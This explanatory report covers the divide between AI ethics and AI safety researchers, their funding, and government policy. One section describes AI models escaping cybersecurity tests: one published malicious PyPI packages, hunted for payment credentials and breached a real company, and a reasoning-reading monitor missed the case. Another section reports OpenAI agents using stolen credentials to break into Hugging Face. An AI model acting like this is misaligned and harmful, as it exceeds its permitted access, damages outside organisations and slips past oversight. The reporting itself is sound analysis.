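In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) repeats the eugenics charge and tests whether safety research neglects racism. Language models sorted the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 they classed as safety research, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

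The method exaggerates the contrast. The models put each paper in exactly one category, and their definition of "AI ethics" included discrimination, so a study of racism in chatbots would usually have counted as ethics. Another of Silva's results avoids this problem because it depends on where papers appeared. Three ethics conferences published 2.5% of all the papers but 55% of the 254 that focused on race. Research on race is therefore concentrated outside the main technical conferences. Eugenic ideas could explain this, but so could researchers' training, the conferences' traditions and what funders pay for.

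Silva also points out that most AI companies' frameworks for severe risks set no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination in theirs. A company might handle the problem under another policy, as Anthropic does, but a threshold in a severe-risk framework can oblige the company to act.

### What a "stochastic parrot" is

Other critics say that powerful AI is a fantasy, and often cite the paper on "stochastic parrots" that Gebru and Bender were writing when Gebru left Google. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. Bender told KQED that a word has a form (its spelling or sound) and a meaning (what people use it to talk about). Fluent speakers take in both at once and easily forget the difference. A language model learns which pieces of words go with which others in a huge collection of text. Its output therefore looks like something a person might say,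 but Bender argues that it differs from text written by someone with something to communicate.

For example, a model trained only on text could learn that "kettle" often appears near "boil", "tea" and "whistle", and write a convincing paragraph about making tea. In Bender's view, it would still have only the form of the word and not its meaning, because it has never seen steam or wanted a drink.

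Philosophers and computer scientists dispute this. One reply is that relations between words reflect relations between things, so a model that learned enough about how words relate would also learn something about how things relate. Newer models also learn from more than text prediction. Many take in pictures, and developers train them with rewards for succeeding at tasks, such as writing code that runs. Predicting a likely next word is therefore only part of what their training encourages.

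In 2022, Sam Altman responded to the phrase "stochastic parrot" by tweeting that he was one "and so are you". Bender thinks this comparison belittles people to make a product seem their equal. She also worries that an employer who sees teachers as machines for producing words may expect to replace them with a chatbot.

Bender's claim is about whether a model understands language, not which tasks it will fail. To predict failure at, say, advanced mathematics, a critic also has to assume that the task requires understanding. If a model then succeeds, either that assumption was wrong or the model understood something after all, and the success alone is not enough to tell which.

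### Predictions of weakness and the record in 2026

Many critics predicted or implied that AI would be weak. Some called language models "spicy autocomplete". Bender told KQED that the technology "doesn't do what it's being sold to do". She also complained of "citations to the future", in which people excuse a product's faults by promising that a later version will work. She said nobody accepts a car that does 35 miles to the gallon because the next one will do 50.

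This is good advice for a buyer such as a hospital, which should judge software by the version it will use on patients. It serves forecasters poorly, because a law written today will apply to later models, and models have improved very quickly.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

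Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years. Anyone who took "spicy autocomplete" to mean that language models could only rearrange existing work was wrong.

Bender's claim about meaning is easier to defend. Lean checks a proof by applying rules to symbols, and nobody thinks it understands prime numbers. A defender could also say that a system that handles only form should do best in mathematics. But if such a system can solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, its lack of understanding doesn't limit its power much.

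Some sceptical predictions also have not been refuted. In Penguin's summary of *The AI Con*, the answer to whether computers are about to be better than humans at everything is "definitely not", and by December 2026 they were not. Mathematics also has an unusual advantage, because Claude can use a computer to check whether a proof works. No such check exists for long conversations about suicide, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 still sometimes handled badly in tests.

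### Models that entered real systems

Anthropic's September 2026 report concerned four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

One model, Claude Mythos 5, decided to upload malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to register there, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and credentials leaked from one of them got the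 model into a real security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this. Anthropic later reran the model from points within the incident, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model continued its attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. This is a good example of the danger Bender sees in talking about software as if it were a person.

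The incidents are more relevant to extinction risk than the Riemann proof, because models harmed outsiders without anyone asking them to. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out the usual argument that an AI could escape human control, and the table compares the argument's steps with Anthropic's findings.

| Step in the argument | What happened in the incidents |
| --- | --- |
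| People fail to specify exactly what they want | The instructions never said which systems were in scope, and models attacked outsiders |
| The AI adopts useful intermediate goals, such as getting resources or protecting itself | Mythos 5 sought money and accounts, but Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task |
| The AI improves itself until it far surpasses people | The tests did not cover this |
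| It resists attempts to stop or change it | Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, and some models tried to stop the task |
| People cannot regain control | Nothing like this happened |

The first row and part of the second support the argument. A model can do serious damage while doing an ordinary assignment, without hating anyone or understanding anything in Bender's sense. These incidents don't support the last three steps, which turn an accident into a catastrophe. The Riemann proof makes the third step somewhat easier to believe, since a system that can do original mathematics might also do original AI research. But it gives no reason to think an AI would turn against people, or could run power stations and chip factories without them.

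Anthropic also tested its monitoring software on the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the behaviour as causing no real harm. Anthropic says newer monitors that can block actions as they happen catch such behaviour reliably. In a re-creation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because Anthropic had removed the usual safeguards and asked for a cyberattack. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the models, though it has agreed to let METR, an outside evaluator, investigate.

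### Whether AI ethics underrates progress

Bristow and colleagues report that many existential-risk researchers think AI ethicists dismiss recent advances without asking whether language models could become the basis of autonomous agents. These researchers also object when their fears are ridiculed as a fetish or a pseudo-religion instead of being met with arguments. Some compare working only on algorithmic harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

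After 2026 the first complaint is largely justified. Models that work alone for ten hours or more and break into companies are autonomous agents by any ordinary definition. An ethicist who still plans for a clumsy text generator will also miss present harms, because an autonomous agent can commit fraud or stalk someone more effectively than a text generator can.

The Titanic comparison works only if the ship is sinking, though. Better models also don't necessarily treat people more fairly. Silva cites a study by Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) of an algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. The algorithm used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. A more capable model would have predicted the costs better and repeated the injustice more precisely. Silva also cites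 Hofmann and colleagues (2024), who found that language models can respond differently to dialects of English associated with Black speakers.

### Whether its remedies are too vague to build

Roytburg and Miller call a second complaint the "Scoping Argument". AI ethicists ask for "justice" or "inclusivity", but engineers have to turn such words into something a computer can optimise or test. Even "fair" is not specific enough, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

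Many of AI ethics' remedies are specific, however. *Gender Shades* showed three companies exactly which errors to reduce, and they reduced them. Other remedies seem vague to engineers because they are not technical. If a welfare agency wrongly stops a family's payments, the family may need a right of appeal more than a better model, and a legislature can define that right precisely.

Ethicists have also criticised their own field for being too technical. Silva cites work by Selbst and colleagues on the "traps" researchers fall into when they misunderstand the society in which people use a system. Correcting a hiring tool's scores does little good, for instance, if managers overrule the tool whenever it recommends a woman.

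Existential-risk researchers have the same difficulty with "alignment". Bristow and colleagues ask whether AI should follow people's stated preferences, their real interests or their values, and whose should prevail when people disagree. Safety researchers often respond by choosing something they can measure. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. A precise score can give engineers more guidance than a vague principle, but it can also measure the wrong thing.

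### Whether speech rules are neutral

Some existential-risk researchers dismiss ethicists' concerns as politically one-sided "pet issues", according to Bristow and colleagues. The criticism is most plausible for rules about what a chatbot may say. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help a stalker, but there is much less agreement about whether it may joke about a religion, or argue that average differences in men's and women's interests explain why fewer women become engineers. One person may see that argument about engineers as a demeaning stereotype, and another as a disputed empirical claim. A company that bans it for "safety" has taken a side in that dispute, even if its staff don't realise it.

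Many ethicists would agree that such rules are not neutral. Roytburg and Miller describe their field as asking whose values and interests a system's objective represents. Many ethicists would add that having no rule is not neutral either, because a model trained on the internet repeats the internet's prejudices. This is a good answer, but their own proposals are not neutral either, so ethicists who ask whose values a company has built into its chatbot should be ready to say whose values would replace them.

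Good intentions can also produce poor rules, as when Google's attempt to show a wider range of people led its image generator to produce historically absurd pictures. One partial check is to swap the groups in a request. If a chatbot will write a joke about one political party but not the same joke about its rival, the company should explain why. The check won't settle every case, since the same words can threaten one group and not another, but it would catch some bias that the people who wrote the rules share.

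Much of AI ethics does not depend on this dispute. For example, a face-analysis product that often mistakes darker-skinned women for men is bad regardless of one's views on offensive jokes.

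## Who funds and employs each community, and how rarely they work together

Two studies of research papers suggest that AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly work apart and seldom discuss each other's arguments, so the people who argue about hype and eugenics are unusual.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller, who found that only 9.5% of 6,442 conference papers used both fields' terms, also examined who had co-written those papers. They had started with 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms and that a language model classified as relevant. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had co-written one.

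Roytburg and Miller put homophily, measured as the share of links that join two people from the same field, at 83.1%. If authors had picked partners without regard to field, the share would have been about half.

However, 51% of these authors had used both vocabularies, and Roytburg and Miller don't seem to have treated them as a separate group when calculating the 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links were with other ethics researchers. All three percentages are consistent with 77 links within ethics and 36 between the fields for every 100 within safety, since 177 of those 213 links is 83.1%. Those proportions include no links to a third group, so the mixed authors were apparently either left out or each assigned to one field. If they were left out, the 83.1% covers only specialists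 and makes the divide look wider than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also write in their summary that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the connections between the fields, which they take as a sign that those connections are fragile. Their detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most links lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. But when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The network would depend on a few prolific people however its members were labelled, so the result is weak evidence of a problem specific to safety and ethics.

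Distance is better evidence. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, which is a real but not enormous gap.

The label "safety" also covers more than fear of catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller drew their safety terms partly from surveys of technical problems such as robustness, meaning whether a model still works on unfamiliar data. They also left out preprints, which researchers post online before or instead of formal review. Much safety research appears as preprints, so the study may have missed many of the people most worried about catastrophe.

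### How often papers discuss the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 3,555 papers, including preprints, published up to July 2025. About half are AI ethics papers from that field's two main conferences. The rest are AI safety papers, drawn from peer-reviewed work and the output of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Treating scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

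| Mode | Engagement | Combination | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Only 32 were confrontational, for example by arguing that a focus on future threats hides the harm AI already does. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but such papers were rare in both fields. The public quarrels between the two communities therefore give a poor idea of what most members do.

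Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a "deliberate refusal" to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores can't show whether it was deliberate. *Gender Shades*, a study of face-analysis software, would almost certainly count as disengaged, though superintelligence had no bearing on its subject. Much of the 95.4% may therefore reflect specialisation.

The scores are also uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared the results with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was a modest 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the human scores were no longer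 independent of the model's.

Only 100 of the papers they checked came from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified 2% of that group, about 67 papers would belong in the other three modes, which contain only 163 in total. More than 93% of papers would still be disengaged, so the main finding is more reliable than the comparisons between the rare modes.

Many papers in both fields nevertheless address the same problems, such as models whose decisions nobody can explain, tests that don't measure what they are meant to, secrecy about training data, and users who trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Researchers in the two fields often want different things from a solution. An ethicist may want an explanation that helps a rejected loan applicant appeal, while a safety researcher may want to monitor what is happening inside the model.

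The 59 bridging papers focus on values. Just over 30% of them deal with moral reasoning, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers, and none deals with robustness against attack. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields could study together how one safeguard affects another. For instance, earlier research found that methods for reducing toxic speech can bias a model against marginalised groups. A filter that blocks slurs may also block a woman describing the abuse she has received.

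Neither study covers trust and safety practitioners. Anthropic's Safeguards team tests the same models for both bias and weapons risks. This is arguably closer cooperation than most co-authored papers involve, but neither study would include it unless someone wrote it up as research.

### Foundations and technology fortunes

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that money may be a main cause of confrontation, but they did not study it.

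Existential-risk research relies heavily on a few people who became rich from technology. Its best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is another major donor. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. Coefficient is also looking for people to start new safety organisations through its *Project Tailwind* programme.

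Accountability groups rely more on foundations with broad social aims, such as Ford, MacArthur and the Omidyar Network. Some of this money comes from technology too, since the Omidyar Network's fortune comes from eBay. In October 2025 these three and seven other foundations announced Humanity AI, a joint fund of $500 million over five years.

These totals are easy to misread because they cover such different things.

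| Money | Amount | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | One AI safety organisation |
| Commitments by Coefficient and Good Ventures to GiveWell's recommendations, 2026–2028 | $4.5 billion | Global health, including malaria |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | More than $81 billion | Investors' purchase of shares in one company |

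The $4.5 billion figure comes from Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve the most lives for the money, so Coefficient's total budget includes spending on things like mosquito nets and overstates its funding for existential risk. Similarly, only part of Humanity AI's money will reach groups that audit algorithms. Humanity AI's funding averages $100 million a year, and the Redwood grant alone equals more than a third of that, though the grant may last for several years.

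These figures can't be used to calculate a ratio between the two communities' budgets. That would require adding up grants for the same year and deciding how to classify work that serves both, such as better methods for auditing models. Both sides are small compared with the share sale, which raised about 160 times Humanity AI's five-year budget.

Coefficient's other giving is also relevant to the distraction argument. In October 2026 it promised a malaria charity future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). This supports the suggestion that if such a funder spent less on existential risk, the money would more likely go to bed nets than to audits of hiring software.

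### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The largest safety donors have a financial interest in the companies they worry about. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, along with Sam Bankman-Fried, according to a discussion on the LessWrong forum. One participant suggested that Anthropic would have found it harder to start up without their money. Another replied that it certainly would not have. Participants also discussed whether the safety work the money supported had made up for the faster progress it may have helped to cause.

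A donor whose wealth grows with AI companies has a reason to dislike strict limits on them. Redwood, which investigated OpenAI, also depends on a funder closely tied to an early investor in OpenAI's rival. Neither fact proves bias. Owning part of an AI company evidently didn't stop Tallinn from backing the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded and which called for the 2023 pause. But accountability researchers examine such links when a technology company pays for research, and they should examine these too.

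Safety funding may soon depend even more on the AI industry's success. Stan puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two AI companies going public. Even 1% of that would be four times Humanity AI's yearly average. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen to safety funding if leading AI companies lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Much of the money comes from the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and Chen suspects Moskovitz and Tallinn also have a lot invested in AI. Foundations such as Ford hold a wider range of investments, though a crash in AI shares would probably hurt them too.

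### Jobs and access

Trust and safety staff depend on companies most directly. Their employer pays them, owns the data they need and can abolish their team, as the layoffs since 2022 have shown. Accountability groups are the most independent of companies, at least since Google removed the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, but they also see the least of what happens inside those companies.

Many existential-risk researchers work for AI companies, where they can study the most powerful models before release. Others work for nonprofits with their own funding, but they still need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or the internal records of an accident. Academics can also have ties to industry. Kasirzadeh, for example, works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

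Employees who disagree with their company can resign, which attracts attention but ends the access that made their warnings worth hearing. A researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The researcher thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

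### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI asked the outside evaluator METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later, and OpenAI defended its decision the next day (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)).

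ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details.

Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and it urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let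 in outside safety monitors.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an investigator can still send them something he was not allowed to share. OpenAI also has secrets worth protecting, since a full description of how its agents escaped might help someone repeat the attack. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the suspected breach and chose the penalty, and it has not published the evidence outsiders would need to check its decision. Google also cited confidential documents when it dismissed Margaret Mitchell in 2021.

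Even if OpenAI's dismissals were justified, they may weaken outside investigations. An investigator such as METR can't ask for a record it doesn't know exists, so it needs staff who will volunteer information. After seeing three colleagues lose their jobs, a cautious employee may share less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing what staff may tell an investigator and by having an independent reviewer examine any alleged breach.

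### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Anthropic's chief executive had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction. In the new statement, the center says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it.

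Constantin (2026) explains the complaint about promises in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. In February Anthropic changed its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped its commitments to pause development on its own if necessary. A company can reasonably argue that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals take the lead, but a promise protects nobody if the company can drop it when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage.

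Anthropic's September claim to have some of the industry's strongest safeguards is compatible with the statement's conclusion, because the most careful company in a dangerous race may still be unsafe. The statement doesn't define a safe AI company, so a reader can't tell whether any company that trains the most capable models could qualify. Whether Anthropic is reckless also depends on whether the race would slow down without it, which no one can test.

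The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, and they included people who rarely agree:

- Émile Torres, who helped to coin "TESCREAL", signed alongside Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone.
- Meetali Jain runs the Tech Justice Law Project, which helps to represent Adam Raine's parents.
- Sarah Gardner co-founded the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group.
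- Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. He and several other signatories run technology companies of their own.

These people have a common opponent, but Soares wants AI development to stop and Verdon wants it to speed up. Critics of Anthropic also disagree about what it has done wrong. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had always focused its safety policy too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The Center for AI Safety instead complains that Anthropic is helping to cause the catastrophe it warns about.

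*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI and has a similar mixture of supporters. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the campaign group Parents RISE!, as well as the Future of Life Institute and Pause AI. Signing a declaration takes far less time and agreement than designing a study together, which may be why the two communities appear together more readily on public statements than on research papers.

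## Where the two agendas compete and combine in government

Groups can easily sign a joint statement, but sharing influence over government is harder. A summit has one agenda and a testing institute has one budget, so officials have to put one group's concerns first.

### The 2023 summit and the letter against it

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Around 150 people from governments, industry and universities attended, according to Forrester's *The UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A Success And A Missed Opportunity* (2023). The agenda focused on extreme risks from "frontier" AI (the most capable models).

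Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak a letter of protest, which Britain's Trades Union Congress helped to coordinate. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and the children's campaign group 5Rights among the signatories. They objected to a "closed door event" at which companies could shape the rules for their own systems. They thought the summit neglected people fired by an algorithm or penalised in loan applications because of their postcode, and wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have an "equal seat at the table".

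They argued that tackling present harms would "lay the foundations" for managing future risks, which they did not ask Sunak to ignore. He had invited a few critics, though this fell far short of giving them an equal say. Amba Kak, who runs AI Now, took part on both days and warned ministers and executives about "the dominance of a handful of private actors" (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, 2023).

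The summit produced a declaration and the first AI safety institutes. The declaration mentioned fairness, bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm, but the institutes mattered more because they had staff who could test models.

Later hosts widened the agenda. The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to safety. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and covered jobs, culture and AI in the public interest, and India followed with an AI Impact Summit in 2026. Accountability groups got more discussion of their subjects but no binding rules. Much of the attention went to economic growth, and in Paris the US vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The groups' limited gains suggest that fear of extinction was not the main thing keeping bias and workers' rights off the agenda.

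### Britain's institute drops bias and takes on crime

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Sunak had promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", The Independent reported. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) said the renamed institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

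The institute would also run a new criminal misuse team with the interior ministry to study crimes including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images. The government listed fraud among the institute's concerns too. The institute's scientists would work with the defence ministry's laboratory on weapons risks.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models (Kyle, 2025). He still counted loss of control among the risks, writing that they might come "from the models themselves". He left bias to other programmes in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination.

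Kyle also insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping bias unless the institute had been doing very little on it. A programme that supports new remedies is a poor substitute for a team that can test a company's model before release.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, The Independent, 2025). The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" (UKTN, 2025). The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the defence partnership, arguing that frontier models' own security weaknesses make them risky for military use.

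Fraud and child abuse, which are among the oldest concerns of trust and safety teams, gained a team of researchers, while AI ethics lost its place, so the change did not simply favour future harms over present ones. Talk of extinction is unlikely to have caused this, since the government was promoting AI as a source of growth at the time. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025).

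### The American institute loses its independence

The US institute changed its name in June 2025 to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". He told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behaviour and oppose "burdensome" regulation by other governments.

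This list left out bias. It also left out loss of control of American models, which Kyle had kept. Existential-risk researchers could still welcome the tests for weapons. Writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name.

That judgement looked less secure a year later. A new director took over in April 2026 and lost the job within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By the autumn it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent head. Its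 budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring more money. Both could happen, but outsiders can't check for softened findings while the reports stay secret.

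The centre is still doing some work. In October, the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with it (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

Much of the government's other testing is classified. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set a secret standard for models with advanced cyberattack abilities, and its director decides which models meet it. Participating companies then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one agency both writes and applies the standard, and proposes that federally funded research centres do independent assessments. The order gives existential-risk researchers a form of the early testing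 they wanted but little evidence that the testing works, and it offers nothing to researchers who study bias.

### Two California laws with a gap between them

Legislators can cover both agendas by passing separate laws, as California did in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, on 29 September and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, on 13 October.

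| | SB 53 | SB 243 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | Developers of the largest models, with most duties limited to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Operators of companion chatbots, whatever their size |
| Main harms covered | Catastrophes, such as an incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content shown to minors |
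| What the company publishes | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Its procedure for responding to suicidal users |
| What it reports to the state | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The number of crisis referrals, every year from July 2027 |
| Who enforces the law | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Injured users, who can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation |

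A company may be subject to both SB 53 and SB 243, but a harm can easily fall outside both laws. Suppose a chatbot helped a user in California plan a shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people. Eight deaths is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and the safety procedure SB 243 requires is for users who might hurt themselves. OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into another company's servers, might not have been reportable either. SB 53 counts such an incident as critical only if the loss of control causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

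Neither law covers biased hiring tools. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to deal with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, but it has fared worse than California's two. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued to block it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

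New York and Illinois have also passed laws for frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that registration has opened. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

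### Parents and AI-safety groups against a ten-year freeze

The best example of cooperation began in May 2025, when Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI models or automated decisions. That threatened rules on chatbots and biased software as well as rules on catastrophic risk.

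On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025) published a letter of opposition from 77 groups. It led the coalition with Encode, the Young People's Alliance and Fairplay, which opposes marketing to children. Encode has worked on both agendas. A student founded it in 2020 to fight a plan to use risk scores like those from COMPAS in California's courts, and it later sponsored a bill on catastrophic risks. By 28 June the coalition had more than 140 members, according to Encode AI (2025).

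*Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* (2025) describes a letter that state legislators also sent. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the organisers, reported that 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent signed it. The other organisers included Mothers Against Media Addiction, Encode and Common Sense.

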